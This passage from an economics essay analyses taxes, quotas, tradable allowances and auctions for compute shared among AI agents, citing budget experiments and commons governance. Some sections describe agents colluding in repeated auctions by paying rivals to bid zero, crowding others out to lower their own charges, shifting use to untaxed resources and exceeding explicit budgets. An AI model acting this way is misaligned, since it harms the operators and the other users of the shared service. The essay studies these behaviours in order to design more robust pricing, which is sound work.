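Other producers may join without any agreement. Suppose a producer with 30% of the power is holding the fee down, and overfilling a block would bring in only a fifth more in tips. Another producer with slightly more than 20% of the power can then gain by also stopping at the target instead of filling its block. Users can also start the process by paying a producer to leave a block empty. With the same tip, this is worthwhile for a user whose transactions would fill about a third of a normal block, if other users are slow to raise their tips.

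The attacker, the other producers and the users can all gain, which makes the scheme hard to police. Their gains come from fees the network would have destroyed, so the cost is spread over everyone who holds the currency. Users also have to watch the producers and work out how much to tip, which the base fee was supposed to spare them.

For compute, the nearest equivalent is a large customer that holds back requests while the provider measures the load, then sends them at the lower rate. As before, whether the customer gains depends on how the value of the work it delays compares with what it saves on the work it sends afterwards.

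One defence is a smaller step. At half of Ethereum's step size, the required share in the example rises from 28% to about 48%, but the fee takes longer to respond to real changes in demand. Averaging the last two blocks makes matters worse. The empty block lowers the fee by only half as much, but it still counts when the next fee is set, so even a completely full block can't bring the fee back up straight away. Azouvi and colleagues propose an average in which each block's weight is a fixed fraction of the next block's. In their simulations, this made the attack profitable in far fewer cases, but the fee responded somewhat more slowly to a surge in demand.

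## Agents that do not bear the tax or shift to what is untaxed

An agent may ignore the tax, because the provider bills the operator who runs it, and the agent's instructions and training may not reward saving the operator money. Even an agent that does economise may cut back only on what the provider measures and keep delaying other agents in ways that are not taxed.

### A tax that agents only partly feel

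Suppose each of the four agents in the running example maximises its payoff minus a fraction w of its tax bill. It then behaves as if the tax rate were wt instead of t, and uses (70 − wt)/7 units. At the right rate of 21, agents with w = 0.5 use 8.5 units each instead of 7, and agents that ignore the tax (w = 0) use 10. Welfare at w = 0.5 is 935, so the tax still recovers three quarters of the 180 points lost to over-use.

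If every agent gives the tax the same weight w, the regulator can compensate by charging 21/w. With a weight of one half, a rate of 42 brings use back to 7 units each. But the operators pay the whole rate. Each owes 294 points for work worth 245, so without a refund an operator would do better to switch its agent off. It could also rewrite the agent's instructions so that the agent gives the tax its full weight. If all four operators do this while the rate is still 42, use falls to 4 units each and welfare falls to 800, its level with no tax.

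A higher rate doesn't work when the agents differ. In the table, two agents give the tax its full weight and two ignore it.

| Rate | Use of each agent that heeds the tax | Use of each agent that ignores it | Total use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 800 |
| 21 | 5 | 12 | 34 | 886 |
| 42 | 0 | 14 | 28 | 784 |

At a tax rate of 42, total use is the efficient 28 units, but the agents that ignore the tax account for all of it, and welfare is lower than with no tax. The best single rate is about 20, which recovers less than half of the welfare loss. A regulator that knew how much weight each agent gives the tax could charge each one a different rate, but no rate affects an agent whose weight is zero.

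Under a fixed tax, the operator has good reason to correct such an agent. If one agent ignores the tax of 21 while the other three respond to it, that agent uses 13 units and leaves its operator 65 points after tax, compared with 98 if it responded too. Under a tracking tax, the incentive reverses. The agent that ignores the tax crowds out the others, which lowers its own rate, and its operator ends up with about 145 points. The agent gains in much the same way as a farsighted agent would, even though it doesn't plan ahead.

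The incentive also depends on the operator paying the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity and water, and treats who pays (the AI's developer, the company that deploys it or the data centre's owner) as a separate choice from what is taxed. For shared compute, the best taxpayer is probably whoever writes the agents' instructions.

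### Telling agents what their calls cost

Several recent experiments gave agents prices or budgets for tools, such as web searches and paid data services, and measured whether the agents economised. None involved a shared resource, but they show whether a cost stated in the prompt affects what an agent does.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 per call. Some agents received no cost information, while others received the prices and a running total of their spending.

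| | GPT-4.1 mini, no prices | GPT-4.1 mini, prices | GPT-5 nano, no prices | GPT-5 nano, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per task | 102.1 | 43.4 | 145.8 | 38.1 |
| Average price per call | 28.2 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Tasks over budget | 65.5% | 32.8% | 75.3% | 12.4% |
| Tasks solved | 19.1% | 30.9% | 18.1% | 48.5% |

This is a strong response. Dividing spending by the average price suggests that GPT-4.1 mini went from about 3.6 calls per task to 1.8, and GPT-5 nano from 5.2 to 1.9, so they saved mostly by making fewer calls and only partly by choosing cheaper tools. But the prompt combined the prices with a hard limit, which a tax normally doesn't have, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the prices from that of the limit.

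*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept prices fixed and varied the budget. In 115 of its tasks, the answer was available only through a deep-research tool, and reaching it cost about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 never used the tool when its budget was 202 units, which was too small to reach the answer. It used the tool in one task with a budget of 370 and in three with a budget of 644. In most runs it made no tool calls.

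In another 72 tasks, agents spent more when they had larger budgets, even though a cheap search was enough. As the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, average spending rose from 34 to 90 for GPT-5.4, from 122 to 191 for Anthropic's Sonnet and from 116 to 248 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini bought unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of these tasks at the largest budget, up from 1.4%. These agents treated the budget partly as an amount to spend, so a company that raises its agents' budgets to cover a new tax may cancel much of the tax's effect.

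The price also has to discourage the calls that are not worth making. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on each question with and without a tool to find out which calls were worth making. On one set of 500 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without web search. When it could decide for itself, it searched on 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85. Searching on the right 39% would have raised the score to 0.94. The models also responded unevenly to information about costs, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often exceeded explicit budgets.

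Suppose an agent could make 100 searches, half worth 10 points each and half worth 2, and the tax is 5 points a search. An agent that can tell which searches are worth the tax drops the 50 poor ones and gets 500 points of value before tax. An agent that drops half its searches at random gets about 300. The regulator sees 50 searches in both cases, so a fall in use after a tax is weak evidence that the tax has worked as intended.

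All these agents ran on models older than the current generation, and better models may judge costs better. An operator can also build the price into the software around the model. Wu, Gong and colleagues recommend this, arguing that an agent's rule for choosing actions must take the budget into account. Liu and colleagues built such a program. Whenever the agent proposes a call, the program predicts the rest of the agent's plan and divides each call's price by its estimated chance of success, to allow for retries. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the program returns the proposal to the agent with the forecast. Agents using it solved 64% and 76% of tasks and never exceeded the budget.

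The tools in these tests had prices, but the agents' own tokens did not. As a side effect, the system with the planning program used 1.7 times as many tokens as the uninformed agents in the GPT-4.1 mini runs and 2.4 times as many in the GPT-5 nano runs. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that shows an agent, before each step, how much of each tool's budget it has used and has left. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a method built around a budget tracker used 4.1 and 5.8 times as many tokens. If the tokens came from a crowded server, generating the extra ones could delay other agents more than the avoided tool calls would have. By contrast, just stating the prices in the prompt reduced token use as well.

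### Charging for one thing when several do harm

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. For instance, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. The employer may therefore do better with weak rewards, or even a fixed wage.

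Charges have a similar effect, since an agent can save money by shifting its use from resources the provider charges for to resources it doesn't. Suppose each request does 2 points of harm to the other agents by taking up a connection, and each thousand tokens does 1 point by taking up computing time. An agent can do a job in three ways that work equally well for it.

| How the agent does the job | Requests | Tokens (thousands) | Harm to others | Bill at 4 points per request | Bill at 2 points per thousand tokens |
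|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long request | 1 | 20 | 22 | 4 | 40 |
| Three ordinary requests | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Twelve short requests | 12 | 4 | 28 | 48 | 8 |

If an agent kept to ordinary requests, either charge would equal the harm of 12 points. But a charge per request is lowest for the single long request, and when the agent switches to it, the harm rises to 22. A charge per token is lowest for the twelve short requests, and switching to those raises the harm to 28.

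An efficient charge needs a separate price for everything that does harm. If the agent makes r requests and uses k thousand tokens, its bill should be:

(harm per request × r) + (harm per thousand tokens × k)

Both harms are the marginal external damage at the efficient level of use. With prices of 2 and 1, the bill equals the harm in every row, and the agent chooses the ordinary requests. This applies the original derivation of the tax to each of the agent's choices separately.

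If the regulator can't measure tokens, Holmström and Milgrom's advice to use weaker incentives applies. Suppose the long request is slower than the three ordinary ones it replaces and loses the agent 5 points. With a tax of 4 points per request, the agent saves 8 points by making one request instead of three, so it switches. With a tax of 2 points, it would save only 4, so it doesn't. Raising the tax per request to cover tokens the regulator can't measure may therefore do more harm than leaving them out.

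Even tokens are not a uniform measure of use. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared agents running on a small and a large model. The large one cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents a task, but would have cost 0.62 to 0.71 cents, as little as the small one, if both models had the same price per token. He and colleagues point out that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a large one that uses far fewer tokens. In such cases, a flat tax per token would push agents towards the large model, although each of its tokens probably takes more GPU time.

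Saving in one place can also raise costs in another, even when the model stays the same. In one spreadsheet task in *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026), rewriting the agent's instructions to save money increased its later API use.

A charge on use would also miss capacity that an agent reserves but leaves idle. An agent that holds a GPU without running anything on it consumes very little, but keeps every other agent off it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on data centres' electricity use encourages them to use less, while one on reserved capacity encourages steadier, more predictable demand. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

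### When the work moves to an untaxed server

Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move computation to places with lower taxes. An agent can do something similar if another API offers the same model. If the other API has plenty of spare capacity, like the rough road in Knight's example, the move harms nobody and the full tax is still right. If it is crowded too, the regulator has to subtract the harm done there:

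tax = damage on the taxed server − share of deterred use that moves × damage on the untaxed one

Suppose one more unit of use does 21 points of damage on either server, but the tax covers only one of them. If half of the deterred use moves to the untaxed server, the best tax is 10.5. If all of it moves, the best tax is zero, because the tax only changes where the harm occurs. The rate can go back to 21 once the tax covers both servers.

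### A fourfold quota rate in Antigravity

Different rates for different software can have similar effects. Subscribers to Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, draw on a quota. When Google (2025) raised the limits, it explained that usage depends on the "work done" by the agent, so simple tasks use less of the quota than complex reasoning. Measuring usage this way is closer to charging for harm than counting requests would be.

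In November 2026 a user called mascarenhas filed a bug report on GitHub about Antigravity's command-line program, saying that custom agents in the new version used up the quota four times as fast per token as in the previous one.

Intended or not, a fourfold rate is efficient only if a token from a custom agent does four times as much harm. This could happen if, for instance, the server can reuse less of its earlier work, but the difference would have to be very large. Otherwise the rate encourages waste. Suppose a custom agent finishes a job with 30,000 tokens and the standard one needs 90,000. At the fourfold rate, the custom agent uses as much quota as 120,000 ordinary tokens, so its user saves quota by switching to the standard agent, which triples the load on Google's servers. The rate also can't influence users who don't know about it beforehand, because by the time their quota runs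 out they have already done the work.

### Splitting and merging accounts

The provider charges accounts, and one operator may have several accounts or share one with others. A uniform price per unit gives operators no reason to split their usage across accounts or combine it, since 7 units at 21 points each cost 147 points whether they go through one account or seven.

A free allowance gives an agent a reason to split its use across several accounts. Suppose every account gets 3 free units and each further unit costs 21. An agent with one account still pays 21 for its last unit, so it uses 7. With four accounts it has 12 free units, more than it would use if everything were free. If all four agents did this, each would go back to using 10 units, and the tax would have no effect. A price that rises with each account's own use has the same weakness, because an agent with several accounts can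 stay in the lowest-priced band on each. A price that rises with all agents' total use avoids this problem. Refunds also reward splitting if the regulator returns a fixed 147 points to each account instead of each agent, because an agent then gains 147 points by opening a second account, even if nobody ever uses it.

A tax based on the other agents' use rewards agents for sharing an account. At the efficient level, each of the four agents pays 21 points a unit because the other three use 21 units in total. If two agents share an account, the others use only 14 units, so the pair's rate falls to 14 and its joint bill falls from 294 points to 196. The lower rate is right only if the two coordinate their use. If they share the account without coordinating, and the rates stay at 14 for the pair and 21 for the other two, each agent in the pair uses about 8.7 units and welfare falls to 970. If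 all four shared one account without coordinating, the rate would be zero and welfare would fall to 800.

Subscriptions also give people a reason to pool accounts, since heavy users can then use the quota that light users don't. Google handles this with rules rather than prices. Its Antigravity terms of 1 December 2026 still ban sharing or pooling accounts, although they allow users to run the unmodified software from other programs (Copes, 2026, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*). A provider that charged everyone the same price per unit would have less need for such a ban.

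## Taxes compared with quotas and tradable permits

A regulator that finds a tax too easy to manipulate can limit use directly, as providers already do with rate limits. For the four agents, a quota of 7 units each yields the same 980 points of welfare as the tax of 21, and the agents pay nothing.

Taxes and quantity limits are equivalent only if the regulator knows what the agents' work is worth. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which does better when the regulator doesn't know this.

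### Weitzman's criterion

Suppose the regulator expects the first term of each agent's payoff to average 70 points a unit, but the actual value is equally likely to be 63 or 77 and is the same for all four agents. The regulator must set either a tax of 21 or a total quota of 28 before it learns the actual value.

Let b be the amount by which the agents' marginal benefit falls with each extra unit of total use, and d the amount by which the marginal external damage rises. If the marginal benefit turns out to be e points higher than expected, the three responses are:

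- The best response is to raise total use by e/(b + d), where benefit and damage are equal again.
- Under a quota, total use stays the same, which is too little.
- Under a tax, the agents raise total use by e/b, until the marginal benefit has fallen back to the tax. That is too much, because the damage has risen in the meantime.

Missing the best level by m units costs m² × (b + d)/2. Subtracting the tax's loss from the quota's, and averaging over the possible surprises, gives Weitzman's result:

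advantage of the tax = σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise, the average of e². The tax does better if the marginal benefit is steeper than the marginal damage, and the quota does better if the marginal damage is steeper. A larger σ² increases the loss from choosing the wrong one but doesn't change which one is better.

In the running example, b is 1.75 and d is 0.75, so the tax does better than the quota. The same agents could instead share a server that easily handles 24 units. Beyond that, marginal damage rises by 5.25 points per unit, reaching 21 at 28 units. The right tax and the right quota stay the same, but the quota now does better because d is 5.25, which is greater than b.

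| | Moderate load (d = 0.75) | Near capacity (d = 5.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best total use if demand is low or high | 25.2 or 30.8 | 27 or 29 |
| Total use under the tax | 24 or 32 | 24 or 32 |
| Total use under the quota | 28 | 28 |
| Average welfare lost under the tax | 1.8 | 31.5 |
| Average welfare lost under the quota | 9.8 | 3.5 |

The better choice changes from a tax to a quota as the efficient load on a queue rises. Suppose that, for the server that handles 100 requests a second, each extra request per second lowers the value of the next one by 0.02 points, apart from the sender's own delay. The slopes are then equal at 80 requests a second, so a tax is better if the efficient load is below 80 and a quota is better if it is above. A quota is also the natural choice for a service that can do exactly six jobs a minute, where the damage jumps at the seventh.

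Weitzman also found that a quota compares better with a tax when demand and damage tend to rise together. This happens with compute whenever a server fails, because the lost capacity makes each request more damaging just as refused agents start to retry and add to demand.

The criterion matters little if the regulator can keep adjusting and users respond at once. A provider could change its price every second, but agents can manipulate such a tracking tax, and it can make them oscillate. Holding the rate fixed avoids much of this but leaves the regulator's errors about demand uncorrected.

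### Trading allowances

Equal quotas are wasteful when agents differ. Suppose the first term is 63 points for two of the agents and 77 for the other two, and the regulator can't tell which is which. With quotas of 7 units each, welfare is still 980 points. A tax of 21 also brings total use to 28 units, but the agents with more valuable work use twice as much as the others, and welfare rises to 1,024. This is why Weitzman found that prices do better relative to quotas as the number of users with independent needs grows.

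Tradable allowances have the same advantage. The regulator gives each agent 7 allowances and lets them trade. If the agents take the allowance price as given, the two with less valuable work sell half of theirs, and welfare reaches its maximum of 1,029. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) dates the idea of tradable pollution permits to 1968 and cites a 1972 proof that, without uncertainty, they are equivalent to a tax at the permit price. In a group of four, however, the allowance price is 28 points and the tax is 21, because total use is fixed under trading, so a buyer's extra unit doesn't slow its own work.

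Trading over time is riskier, because agents that could save allowances overnight and spend them at noon could overload the server without exceeding the daily total. Weitzman compared such saving and borrowing with a fixed tax and a fixed quota over two periods, and found that the better of the two fixed instruments always does at least as well, even if firms foresee their costs perfectly. When demand in the two periods is unrelated and equally uncertain, the advantage or disadvantage of saving and borrowing relative to a fixed quota is half that of a tax. Moving allowances between periods lets firms even out their own costs but makes the damage less even.

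A daily pool of credits is different because it matters how many credits remain, not when during the day an agent spends them. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* makes a similar distinction for pollution and favours saving permits where the harm comes from an accumulated stock.

### A quota with a price for overuse

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined charges with licences. Users hold licences, pay a charge for each unit they use beyond them and receive a smaller payment for each licence they leave unused. On the nearly full server, the regulator could set a quota of 28 units, charge 26.25 points for each unit above it and pay 15.75 for each unused one. The agents would then use 29 units if demand is high and 27 if it is low. Each is the best level for that demand, so the loss disappears.

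The fit is perfect only because demand had two possible levels. But a well-chosen hybrid can't do worse than a tax or a quota, since the regulator could always set its rates to make it work like either one. GitHub's pool of Copilot credits already works partly like this if the firm chooses to pay for extra use, though the price doesn't depend on how busy the servers are.

Adding more steps to the hybrid makes it a rate that rises with use. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) found that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure of costs overall, and flatter when it can see that firms differ. If the rate depends on each account's use, account splitting is again a problem.

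### Paying for the loss to others

An auction can find out what the agents' work is worth instead of guessing. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, named after three economists, the agents report their values, the regulator chooses the allocation with the highest total, and each agent pays:

(the most the others could have had if the agent had wanted nothing) − (what the others have now)

The other three agents could have earned 918.75 points with the resource to themselves. They earn 735 when the fourth shares it efficiently, so the auction charges the fourth the difference, 183.75. The Pigouvian tax would charge it 147, the damage done by the last unit multiplied by the 7 units it uses. The auction charges more because it covers the agent's whole effect on the others, including the work they give up to make room. Under either charge, an agent has no reason to take a unit that reduces the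 others' earnings by more than it adds to its own.

This is the charge that would stop a farsighted agent from profiting by crowding out the others. The regulator can calculate it here because the agents report their payoffs and do best by reporting truthfully, as with bids for faster service.

The auction that Harris and colleagues designed for language-model servers gets urgent work done first but doesn't reduce over-appropriation. It sets the order within a batch of waiting requests and calculates each user's payment against a baseline in which that user bids zero but its requests stay in the queue. A user that bids zero therefore pays nothing, however many requests it sends, so the provider would still need a tax or a quota on total use.

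### What repetition and collusion do to the auction

With a single item for sale, the payment rule becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, had two programs bid in this auction millions of times, using the same multiplicative-weights rule as the agents that oscillated between two servers. The item was worth 1 to the first program's user and 0.5 to the second's. The first program won almost every time, as it should, but paid only about 0.27 on average. The second program lost no matter what it bid, so it never learned that bidding 0.5 was better than bidding 0.1.

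The low price gives users a reason to mislead their own agents. A user who values the item at 0.4 should lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. But if she tells her agent that it is worth 1, the agent wins every time and pays about 0.27, while the more valuable job goes unserved. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found no such incentive for a common class of learning rules, provided the bids settle. With these agents, the auction that is truthful in theory therefore gives users more reason to lie than the first-price auction does. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents (2024)* proposes occasionally running a different truthful auction, so that a losing agent can learn which bids are better.

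A language model that can read the rules might bid its true value from the start, if it has one. *The Deterministic Horizon (2026)* argues that it may not have one, because its preferences change with the prompt, and proves that some prompts make truthful bidding a losing strategy. The proof doesn't show how common such prompts are. Operators can avoid the problem by setting the value themselves and leaving the bidding to ordinary software.

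Collusion is harder to prevent. In the earlier example, the winner of first place paid 3 points, the value of that place to its rival. If the rival agrees to bid zero, the winner pays nothing and can share the saving with the rival. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents (2024)* shows that learning agents have a reason to make such payments in any repeated second-price auction. The winner pays each rival a tiny amount to bid zero, and the rivals learn to do so. The right agent still goes first, but the price it pays for its place no longer reflects the delay it causes.

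### Which failures each instrument avoids

| Instrument | Oscillation | Influence on the rate | Collusion | Agents that ignore the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tax | Adds none | Possible before the rate is set | Leads to under-use | Over-use continues |
| Tracking tax | Can make it worse | Serious | Worse under-use | Over-use continues |
| Fixed quota | Limits the peaks | Only if past use earns a larger quota | Does little harm | Quota still holds |
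| Tradable allowances | Total is capped, but the price may swing | Large traders can move the price | Can distort the price | They may buy too much |
| Auction | Bids may never settle | None in one round, possible over many | Lowers payments | They bid too much |

A quota works even on an agent that doesn't care about money, because the server refuses requests above the limit. Under the tax of 21, one such agent used 13 units, but it can't exceed a quota of 7. Making quotas tradable removes this protection. Two agents that ignore the allowance price could buy all 28 allowances, and welfare would fall to 784, below its level with no regulation. A provider should therefore be slow to make quotas tradable when it doesn't know how agents respond to prices.

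Agents can avoid a tax, quota or permit scheme by switching to a resource it doesn't cover. A quota also restricts valuable and wasteful requests alike, and agents may still rush to use it as soon as it resets.

### Two proposals for taxing or capping AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computation companies use to run their models, but not to train them. The aim is to cut emissions and to help smaller firms, which could sell the allowances they save by being efficient. A public body would give out the allowances for free to keep companies from moving abroad. Each company's share would be its level of computation multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor.

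They prove that a company uses less computation under the scheme. In their model, if an operation costs 0.01 and an allowance costs another 0.01, one company's use falls from 10 units to about 7. But they assume the allowance price instead of deriving it from the cap, so a tax of 0.01 per operation would reduce use by the same amount.

The way the scheme hands out allowances also weakens it. If a company exactly meets the benchmark, each operation it runs now earns it the right to about one more later. The scheme would then reward energy efficiency but do little to limit total computation. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that their analysis covers a single year and does not include saving allowances. They also discuss the objections that regulation may slow growth and innovation, burden small firms and weaken national security.

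Faivre and Cen consider taxes rather than permits, and argue that taxes can discourage harm, share AI's costs and gains more fairly, and pay for oversight. One harm is higher electricity bills for people who live near data centres. In Ohio, one utility told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen warn that electricity used for AI is hard to separate from other use, that someone other than the intended payer may bear the cost, and that industry may capture the process. They consider taxes a poor remedy for violations of rights, such as loss of privacy.

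Both proposals concern harm to third parties, which a charge among agents sharing a pool doesn't cover. A request to an idle server should carry no congestion charge, but it still uses electricity. An energy tax is also a poor substitute for a congestion charge. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and estimates of about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query. At those rates, the tax on a million queries would be about $16 at any hour, which would give users little reason to avoid busy hours.

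Revenue from a congestion charge can go back to the agents' operators, but the neighbours, who get none of the benefit, have a better claim to the revenue from an energy tax.

### Rules made by the users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without a tax or a private owner. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles (2026)* lists the principles she drew from the successful ones. In these communities, it is clear who may use the resource, the users help make the rules, someone monitors both the users and the resource, and penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence. Users also have an accessible way to settle disputes, and higher authorities recognise the community's right to organise itself.

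Monitoring and penalties can partly replace each other. According to the formal condition in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources (2026)*, users keep to the rules if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. One of the four agents gains about 55 points by breaking an agreement to use 7 units each, so the penalty must exceed about 550 points if the others catch it one time in ten, but only about 55 if they always catch it. A provider logs every request, so it could keep penalties mild if it can connect each account to its operator.

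Some of the other principles fit AI agents less well. *Deliberative Curation (2026)* proposes penalties that escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspensions and finally bans. It points out that an agent with no memory between runs won't learn from a warning. Penalties can still contain the harm such an agent does, but they have to reach its operator to change its behaviour.

Agents can also write their own rules, including quotas. In Rehm's simulated fishery, they passed about 35% of the catch limits they proposed. But small changes in how a proposal was presented had a large effect on their votes. The same law to expel a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member, and 55% when the expulsion would only happen in a later round. If a provider wants users to help make the rules, it would be safer to ask the operators than the agents.

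Reid and colleagues doubt that organisations will restrain their agents voluntarily, because those that do lose out to those that don't. They recommend limits enforced by the shared infrastructure, including automatic cut-offs with secret thresholds, which are harder for agents to game. But secrecy is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's idea that users should help make the rules, and operators can't plan around a limit they don't know.

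Like bargaining, Ostrom's approach is most promising where a few operators who know one another share a resource for a long time, such as teams on a company's cluster. For large systems, Ostrom recommended several layers of organisation, a principle that *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence (2026)* calls "nested enterprises". A provider could set one price or quota for each company and let the company's teams decide how to share it.
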